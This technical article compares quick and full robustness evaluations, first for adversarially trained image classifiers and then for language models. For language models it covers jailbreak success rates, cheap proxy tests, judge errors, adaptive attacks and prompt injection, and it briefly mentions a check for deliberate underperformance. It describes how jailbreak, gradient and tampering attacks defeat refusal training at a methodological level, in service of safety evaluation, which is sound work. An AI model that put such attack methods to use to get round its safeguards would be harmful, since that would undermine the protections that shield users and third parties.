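Some peaks in the curve reflect real differences between checkpoints. In the experiment with 500,000 extra images, robust test error varied by more than four points between late epochs, far more than the sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 images. Choosing one of the better checkpoints is legitimate as long as a separate set of images confirms the result.

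### Whether PGD and AutoAttack favour the same checkpoint

Early stopping usually relies on a quick attack, but developers want the checkpoint that is most robust under the full suite. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the quick-check accuracies of two checkpoints and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their evaluation gaps. The difference between their accuracies under the full suite, $f_1$ and $f_2$, is

$$f_1-f_2 = (q_1-q_2)-(g_1-g_2).$$

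Two checkpoints can rank differently under PGD-10 and AutoAttack only if the evaluation gap, the drop in accuracy from PGD-10 to AutoAttack, differs between them. Suppose the first checkpoint leads the second by one point under PGD-10. If the first has a gap of seven points and the second a gap of five, the first trails by one point under AutoAttack.

Two studies report AutoAttack accuracy both for the checkpoint that PGD selected on validation images and for the last one. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) used PGD-10 for the selection. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used PGD-40 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255 without extra training data:

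| Training | Network | AutoAttack, selected checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.02% | 42.48% | −5.54 |
| PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.77% | 46.78% | −4.99 |
| PGD with weight averaging | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.38% | 52.25% | −1.13 |
| PGD with block-wise WOT | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.23% | 53.89% | +1.66 |
| TRADES, 400 epochs | WideResNet-28-10 | 54.57% | 44.89% | −9.68 |
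| TRADES, 800 epochs | WideResNet-28-10 | 53.13% | 44.58% | −8.55 |

The first two rows and the last two show that robust overfitting also appears under AutoAttack. In those runs, the checkpoint selected with PGD was five to ten points more robust than the final one. The quick check is therefore accurate enough to avoid the large drop in robustness at the end of training.

Wang and colleagues also give PGD-40 accuracy on the test images for the same pairs of checkpoints, so the change in the evaluation gap can be calculated:

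| Training | PGD-40, selected | PGD-40, last | Evaluation gap, selected | Evaluation gap, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 epochs, no generated images | 55.23% | 46.21% | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| 800 epochs, no generated images | 53.86% | 45.75% | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| 400 epochs, 20 million generated images | 64.65% | 64.80% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 800 epochs, 20 million generated images | 66.61% | 66.72% | 0.95 | 1.09 |
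| 2,400 epochs, 20 million generated images | 68.43% | 68.39% | 1.12 | 1.09 |

All these gaps are much smaller than the usual five to seven points for PGD-10. The extra steps alone are unlikely to explain this, so the training method or the loss used in the PGD-40 attack probably contributed.

Without generated images, the gap between PGD-40 and AutoAttack accuracy doubled in the 400-epoch run. If nearly all the images that fail under PGD-40 also fail under AutoAttack, the sampling error of this change is about 0.14 points, so the increase is probably real for that model. The increase did not harm the choice of checkpoint, because the gap was larger at the worse checkpoint. Accuracy fell by 9.02 points under PGD-40 and by 9.68 under AutoAttack, so the quick check slightly understated the damage from robust overfitting.

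With generated images, the gap stayed nearly constant. In the 800-epoch run, which checkpoint was better depended on the attack. The last checkpoint was 0.11 points better under PGD-40 and 0.03 points worse under AutoAttack, but differences this small have no practical importance.

The WideResNet with block-wise WOT is a more serious case because its last checkpoint was 1.66 points more robust than the selected one. WOT (weighted optimization trajectories) stores the last few changes to the weights, each covering 400 batches, and multiplies each change by a factor between 0 and 1. It uses the factors that give the lowest loss on attacked held-out images. The block-wise version uses separate factors for different parts of the network.

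Averages over three training runs varied by at most 0.3 points in this study, so chance differences between runs don't easily explain a gain of 1.66. The evaluation gap may have changed, but the study doesn't report PGD accuracy for the same two checkpoints. Another possible explanation is a poor choice of checkpoint. WOT's accuracy under PGD-10 did not decline late in training, so many checkpoints may have had similar validation scores, and sampling error in the validation set may have determined which one was chosen. If the validation set included the images that WOT uses to choose its factors, the validation scores would also have been too high by varying amounts.

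In the same study, WOT reached a final AutoAttack accuracy of 48.96% on the smaller network when its factors were chosen on held-out images, but 41.02% when they were chosen on training images. With held-out images, the average factor fell close to zero in the second half of training, which means WOT almost stopped changing the weights. Part of its benefit therefore probably comes from a gradual form of early stopping.

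The gap can change more when gradient masking appears partway through a run, as in the unstable TRADES runs and the single-step collapses that PGD-10 missed. Zhang and colleagues' SVHN results may be another example. TRADES scored 62.52% under PGD-10 and 43.20% under AutoAttack, while PGD training scored 54.36% and 46.41%. Zhang and colleagues report the highest accuracy among the checkpoints they tested, so the PGD-10 and AutoAttack figures may come from different checkpoints. If so, the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 result had an evaluation gap of at least 19 points. Adding their penalty to TRADES lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 0.6 points but raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.5 points.

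Wang and colleagues tested only two checkpoints per run because AutoAttack takes so long, so their results cannot show whether a checkpoint in between was better. Learning how the evaluation gap develops would require running the full AutoAttack suite at regular intervals throughout training.

Developers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong checkpoint without testing every epoch. They can save about ten checkpoints with high PGD-10 scores, preferably from epochs some distance apart, and run APGD-CE and APGD-T on the same 1,000 validation images for each. At the speeds that Melis and colleagues measured for a WideResNet-28-10, this would take about an hour and a half. The test would probably reveal a gap that differs by five points between checkpoints, but 1,000 images are too few to reliably separate two checkpoints that differ by half a point.

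### How generated training images changed the picture

A common explanation of robust overfitting is that the training set is too small, though Wang and colleagues note that researchers still debate the cause. To test the effect of more data, they generated images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, and they generated pictures for each class separately, so every image had a label.

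Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, so generated data did not make an epoch longer. In the runs below, 30% of the images in each batch were originals. All the models were WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with TRADES for 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Selected epoch | AutoAttack, selected checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
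| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With more generated images, the best checkpoint came later and robustness fell less after it. With 500,000 or more, the selected and last checkpoints were equally robust. The small differences in the last two rows mean little, since five identical runs with a million generated images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

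These results fit the idea that overfitting comes from repetition. Over 400 epochs, the model trains on 14 million generated images, counting repeats. If only 50,000 of these are distinct, each one is used about 280 times. With 500,000 distinct images, each is used 28 times, and random augmentation varies the image each time. The original images also appear less often, about 120 times each instead of the 400 times they would appear without generated images. But generated images add variety as well as reducing repetition, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

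Generated images made longer training useful again. Without them, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the selected checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%. The 400-epoch model trained with generated images was therefore underfitted, even though its robust accuracy was nine points higher than the best model's without them. Wang and colleagues treat the fact that its last checkpoint was better than the selected one as a sign of underfitting, but the difference was only 0.15 points, and the gain from longer training is much stronger evidence.

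Enough generated data makes the choice of checkpoint less important. Wang and colleagues nevertheless kept early stopping as their default, since it takes little compute and protects against a bad final epoch. Pan and Yao still selected their checkpoints with a quick check in 2026.

In the eight-method comparison by Luo and colleagues, the robust generalisation gap under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found gaps of 44 points for TRADES and 51 for PGD training on the same type of network. The training schedules probably explain much of this difference, because Luo's models trained for only 20 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, while Zhang's trained for 100. Robust generalisation gaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the models come from similar points in training.

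Luo and colleagues also ran their eight methods with 50,000 generated images. They report that, on the WideResNet-28-10, the images raised AutoAttack accuracy for all eight but narrowed the robust generalisation gap for only six. With SGLR, for example, the gap grew from 9.4 to 11.3 points while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.7 points. These figures need independent confirmation, because the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy in the table is exactly 2.50 points higher than a ResNet-18's for seven of the eight methods. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

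## Quick and full evaluation of language models

Developers of language models must also choose between quick and full tests, but they measure robustness differently. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. An attack, called a jailbreak, rewords the request or adds text to it so that the model answers anyway. Evaluators have no correct label to compare the answer with, so a second language model, the judge, usually decides whether the answer is harmful.

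### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. Suppose the evaluators make $M$ attempts at each of $n$ requests, and let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge finds the answer to attempt $j$ at request $i$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le M} J_{ij}.$$

As in AutoAttack, an input counts as broken if any attack on it succeeds. A low attack success rate is good, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is by underestimating the rate.

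Text attacks have no natural perturbation budget. An attacker may rewrite the whole request as long as its goal stays the same, so evaluators limit the number of attempts or the computing time instead. An attack success rate means little unless evaluators also state which attacks they used and what limits they set.

The judge adds another source of error. An apparent success against an image classifier is certain to be real, but one against a language model may be a harmless answer that the judge misclassified as harmful. The measured attack success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

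### Why training and testing use different inputs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers then turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers. An attack can change any of these numbers by small amounts, so it can follow gradients much as PGD does with pixel values.

An attack on text can only change whole tokens. A gradient can suggest which replacement might help, but the attack has to run the model to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one step of a common gradient-based text attack takes as much computation as about 131 forward passes, compared with about three for a gradient step on the embeddings.

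Adversarial training needs an attack for every update, so developers often save time by attacking the embeddings or deeper representations during training. The final test uses text because most real attackers can only send text. A model that resists small changes to the embeddings may still fail on a rewritten request, which may change the internal representations much more. Conversely, an attack on the embeddings may succeed with values that don't correspond to any text.

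### Three cheap tests and an expensive one

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tests that take little compute can predict the result of one that takes much more. The experiments used 300 harmful requests and 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than ten billion parameters. The models included ordinary chat models, adversarially trained ones and others fine-tuned for safety by different methods.

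Their full test combined six published text attacks and made 727 attempts per request, or more than seven million in total. An attempt succeeded only if two judge models both found the answer harmful. They compared this test with three cheap proxies:

- Plain requests: the model receives the harmful request unchanged and gives one answer.
- Prefilling: the request stays unchanged, but the evaluator supplies the opening words of the model's answer.
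- Embedding-space attack: the evaluator uses gradients to change the embeddings instead of the text.

The measured times per request, on one H100 graphics processor, lead to these totals:

| Test | One request | One model, 300 requests | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | about 1 s | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Prefilling | about 1 s | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Embedding-space attack | about 5 s | 25 minutes | 8 hours |
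| Six text attacks | 1,731 s | 144 hours | 120 days |

Running the full test on all 33 models would take almost 4,800 hours on one processor. Few research groups could repeat this for every new model, let alone for every checkpoint.

### A good ranking but a poor estimate of risk

Beyer and colleagues used two main kinds of correlation to compare the proxies with the full test. Pearson correlation measures how close the results are to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks under the two tests and there are $n$ models without ties, it is

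$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Across model families, plain requests reached a Spearman correlation of 0.94, while the other two proxies reached 0.90 and 0.79. Kendall's $\tau$ for plain requests was 0.83, which means that they put about 92% of model pairs in the right order if no models were tied.

But plain requests say little about the level of risk. Their success rate was mostly below 5%, except on models that failed on almost every request in the full test. An invented example with 300 requests shows how a test can rank models perfectly and still give a poor estimate of risk:

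| Model | Successful plain requests | Plain rate | Full-test rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| B | 2 | 0.7% | 60% |
| C | 4 | 1.3% | 85% |
| D | 90 | 30% | 100% |

The order is the same under both tests, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.65, because three more successful plain requests correspond to a 70-point rise in the full test. For variants of Llama 3 8B, the real Pearson correlation for plain requests was 0.62, lower than for the other two proxies.

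The ranking probably works because models that sometimes answer plain harmful requests also have refusals that attacks can easily overcome. A developer can use the plain rate to decide which of two models to examine first, but should not report it as an estimate of how often attacks succeed. The error can be many tens of points, whereas the error for PGD-10 on image classifiers is usually five to seven.

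The embedding-space attack is better for estimating the full-test rate, and the best linear correlation in the study's summary, 0.87, appears to come from it. But developers would first need full-test results for similar models to convert one rate into the other.

### How many requests the check needs

With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better than plain requests did. With 50 or more, plain requests were better.

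A small check can miss harmful answers by chance. If a model answers 1% of plain harmful requests, a check with 50 requests has a 61% chance of finding no harmful answer. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. Several models may therefore have a measured rate of exactly zero in a small check, which makes it impossible to rank them from that check.

Fifty requests are too few for some models. If the true rate is 0.2%, there is a 55% chance of finding nothing even with 300 requests. Beyer and colleagues expect that more robust models will need more requests. The high correlation comes from models with very different levels of robustness, so it may be lower among models that are all hard to attack.

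### Checkpoints from robustness training

Beyer and colleagues also tested the proxies on checkpoints of Llama 3 8B taken after 1 to 300 steps of robustness fine-tuning with circuit breakers. This method makes the model produce meaningless text when it begins to give a harmful answer. For each of the three proxies, checkpoints with a lower success rate generally also had a lower success rate under the six text attacks. Beyer and colleagues write in the main text that plain requests ranked these checkpoints considerably better than the other two proxies did, but they describe the correlations as similar in a figure caption.

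They also fine-tuned the model with adversarial training in embedding space. All three proxies correlated strongly with the full test, but the comparison covered only four checkpoints. A random ranking of four checkpoints would be completely correct one time in 24.

These results support using a quick check to choose which checkpoints to test in full. They are weaker evidence that the check would detect failed training. After adversarial training in embedding space, an embedding-space check nearly repeats the training attack, and in single-step training of image classifiers, a check that resembled the training attack missed complete collapses. Plain requests at least test something other than the training attack.

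### When cheap and expensive attacks disagree

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attack success on 200 requests, with up to ten attempts per request. They used an attack based on fixed templates, one in which another language model rewrites the request, and one that follows gradients. The first two took about 0.5 to 1 hour per model on a graphics processor, and the gradient-based attack took 3 to 10 hours. These are some of their results:

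| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% | 75% | 67% |

The four Tulu 3 models are checkpoints from successive stages of training. Their robustness ranking was the same under all three attacks, although the last two were too close to separate under the gradient-based attack. The final checkpoint was less robust than the one after training on example answers, which a quick test after each stage would have shown.

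The results for the two Qwen models show the risk of relying on one kind of attack. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. It did slightly better than the original under the template attack and much better under rewriting, but the gradient-based attack succeeded almost twice as often against it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to resist natural-sounding attacks, but that its training didn't cover the unusual strings the gradient-based attack produces.

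The quick attacks might still have chosen the right model. If a request counts as broken when any of the three attacks succeeds, the rate is at least 98% for the original and at least 83% for SafeRL, so SafeRL could be better overall. The study also did not include plain requests, so it doesn't directly test the best proxy from the earlier comparison.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied proxies that tend to overestimate the risk. These proxies are attacks in which the evaluator changes the model's internal numbers or briefly trains it further, which gives the evaluator more power than a user has. They tested the attacks on 65 checkpoints of Llama 3 8B, nearly all produced by eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge, and measured how much of that knowledge each attack recovered.

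The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 checkpoints, and at least as much as private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The success of several tampering attacks also correlated with the success of text attacks, though less strongly for the institute's attacks.

A test that overestimates the risk is useful when a missed weakness would be worse than a false alarm. However, there is little evidence that such a test can predict jailbreaks. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of their own text attacks on nine models fine-tuned to refuse or comply with harmful requests, though this sample is too small to be conclusive.

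### Predicting the result of many attempts

A cheap test can also make fewer attempts and then estimate what more attempts would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. From $n$ attempts per request, they estimate the success rate at a larger number $N$:

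$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The program fits $\alpha$ to the number of successes for each request. Suppose 80% of requests get a harmful answer within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The predicted share of requests that still have not gotten a harmful answer after 1,000 attempts is $0.2\times0.1^{0.4}$, or 8%, so the predicted success rate is 92%.

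A simpler estimate uses the success rate observed for each request as its true chance of success per attempt. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the estimated chance that a later attempt will succeed is zero. But if the true chance is 0.2% per attempt, there is an 82% probability that 100 attempts will all fail and only a 14% probability that 1,000 will.

Feng and colleagues compared both estimates on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, their method had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler one. Their method's largest error was a 6-point underestimate.

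The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. According to one judge, the random attack's success rate after 1,000 attempts was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The forecast therefore applies to only one attack, and another may do much better.

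Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures too rare to appear in a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even when a model refuses a request, evaluators can estimate the small probability that it would answer. The method transforms the ten highest probabilities, fits a line to them, and extends the line to a larger number of requests. In cases involving misuse, it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

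That accuracy is useful for judging whether a failure is likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is too coarse to distinguish two similar checkpoints. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

### Errors made by the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five attacks. One judge had already flagged all the answers as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper attaches that percentage to the harmless answers, apparently by mistake. Four other judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

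These four included both judges that Beyer and colleagues used. They required both judges to agree, which should remove some false alarms, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes give the same wrong verdict. The labelled answers are also harder than average, because the researchers left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. The judges are therefore likely to be much more accurate over all answers.

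False alarms affect a full test more than a quick one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, and these errors are independent. A model that never gives a harmful answer would have an attack success rate of 0.1% with one plain request and 52% with 727 attempts per request. Real errors are not independent, but part of the difference between a quick and a full test may still come from the judge's errors.

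Evaluators can reduce this error by having people check a sample of the apparent successes. They can also collect several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also multiplies the measured success rate by the share of apparent successes that people confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack based on very many attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest.

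### Attackers who adapt

Even Beyer and colleagues' full test used a fixed set of attacks with standard settings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences that stop almost every attack in public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise its main result as attack success rates above 90% against 12 recent defences, most of which had looked almost perfect in their developers' tests.

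*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures a similar difference for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across several defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The average increase over two models was 15.8 percentage points. Some defences with the lowest rates under fixed attacks reached 50% under adaptive ones, so even the ranking of defences under fixed attacks could be misleading.

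The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases because running them on every case would have taken too much compute. At a success rate near 40%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of almost eight percentage points for a single defence, so the averages are more informative than any small difference between two defences.

An adaptive test can also give a lower success rate than a fixed one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), this happened mostly with weak defences that fixed attacks had already broken. Its search had to produce new text rather than reuse the known attacks it started from. Counting the known attacks' successes as well would have prevented this, as it does for image classifiers.

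An evaluation that gives the attack little computing time can overstate the benefit of adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that score texts, for example to rank search results. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more when the attack budget was small than when it was larger.

None of these studies repeats Beyer and colleagues' comparison using adaptive attacks, so it is unknown whether plain requests would still rank models well by their robustness to an attacker who designs a new attack for each model.

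### What developers report about training snapshots

Published safety reports only partly describe how developers divide their tests between training and release. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 lists tests on a near-final checkpoint and on a release version. OpenAI judged that results from earlier risk tests still applied because the later changes were small improvements in areas such as following instructions.

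OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. According to the system card for *GPT-5*, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for a setting that uses more parallel computation, because it considered results from the ordinary reasoning setting "strong proxies".

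Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of the model's safeguards, including new and harder ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage about a lighter check on 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, taken from two snapshots during training and the final one. Another model graded the records for refusals and deliberate underperformance, so the check did not measure resistance to attacks.

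These passages show that developers test several snapshots and sometimes carry results over from one version to another, but they don't describe a regular schedule of light robustness tests followed by a full one. Carrying results over is reasonable when little has changed, but the Tulu 3 results show that later training can undo much of a model's robustness. Developers could check for this by running the same 300 plain requests on both versions, which would take about ten minutes for models of the size Beyer and colleagues studied.
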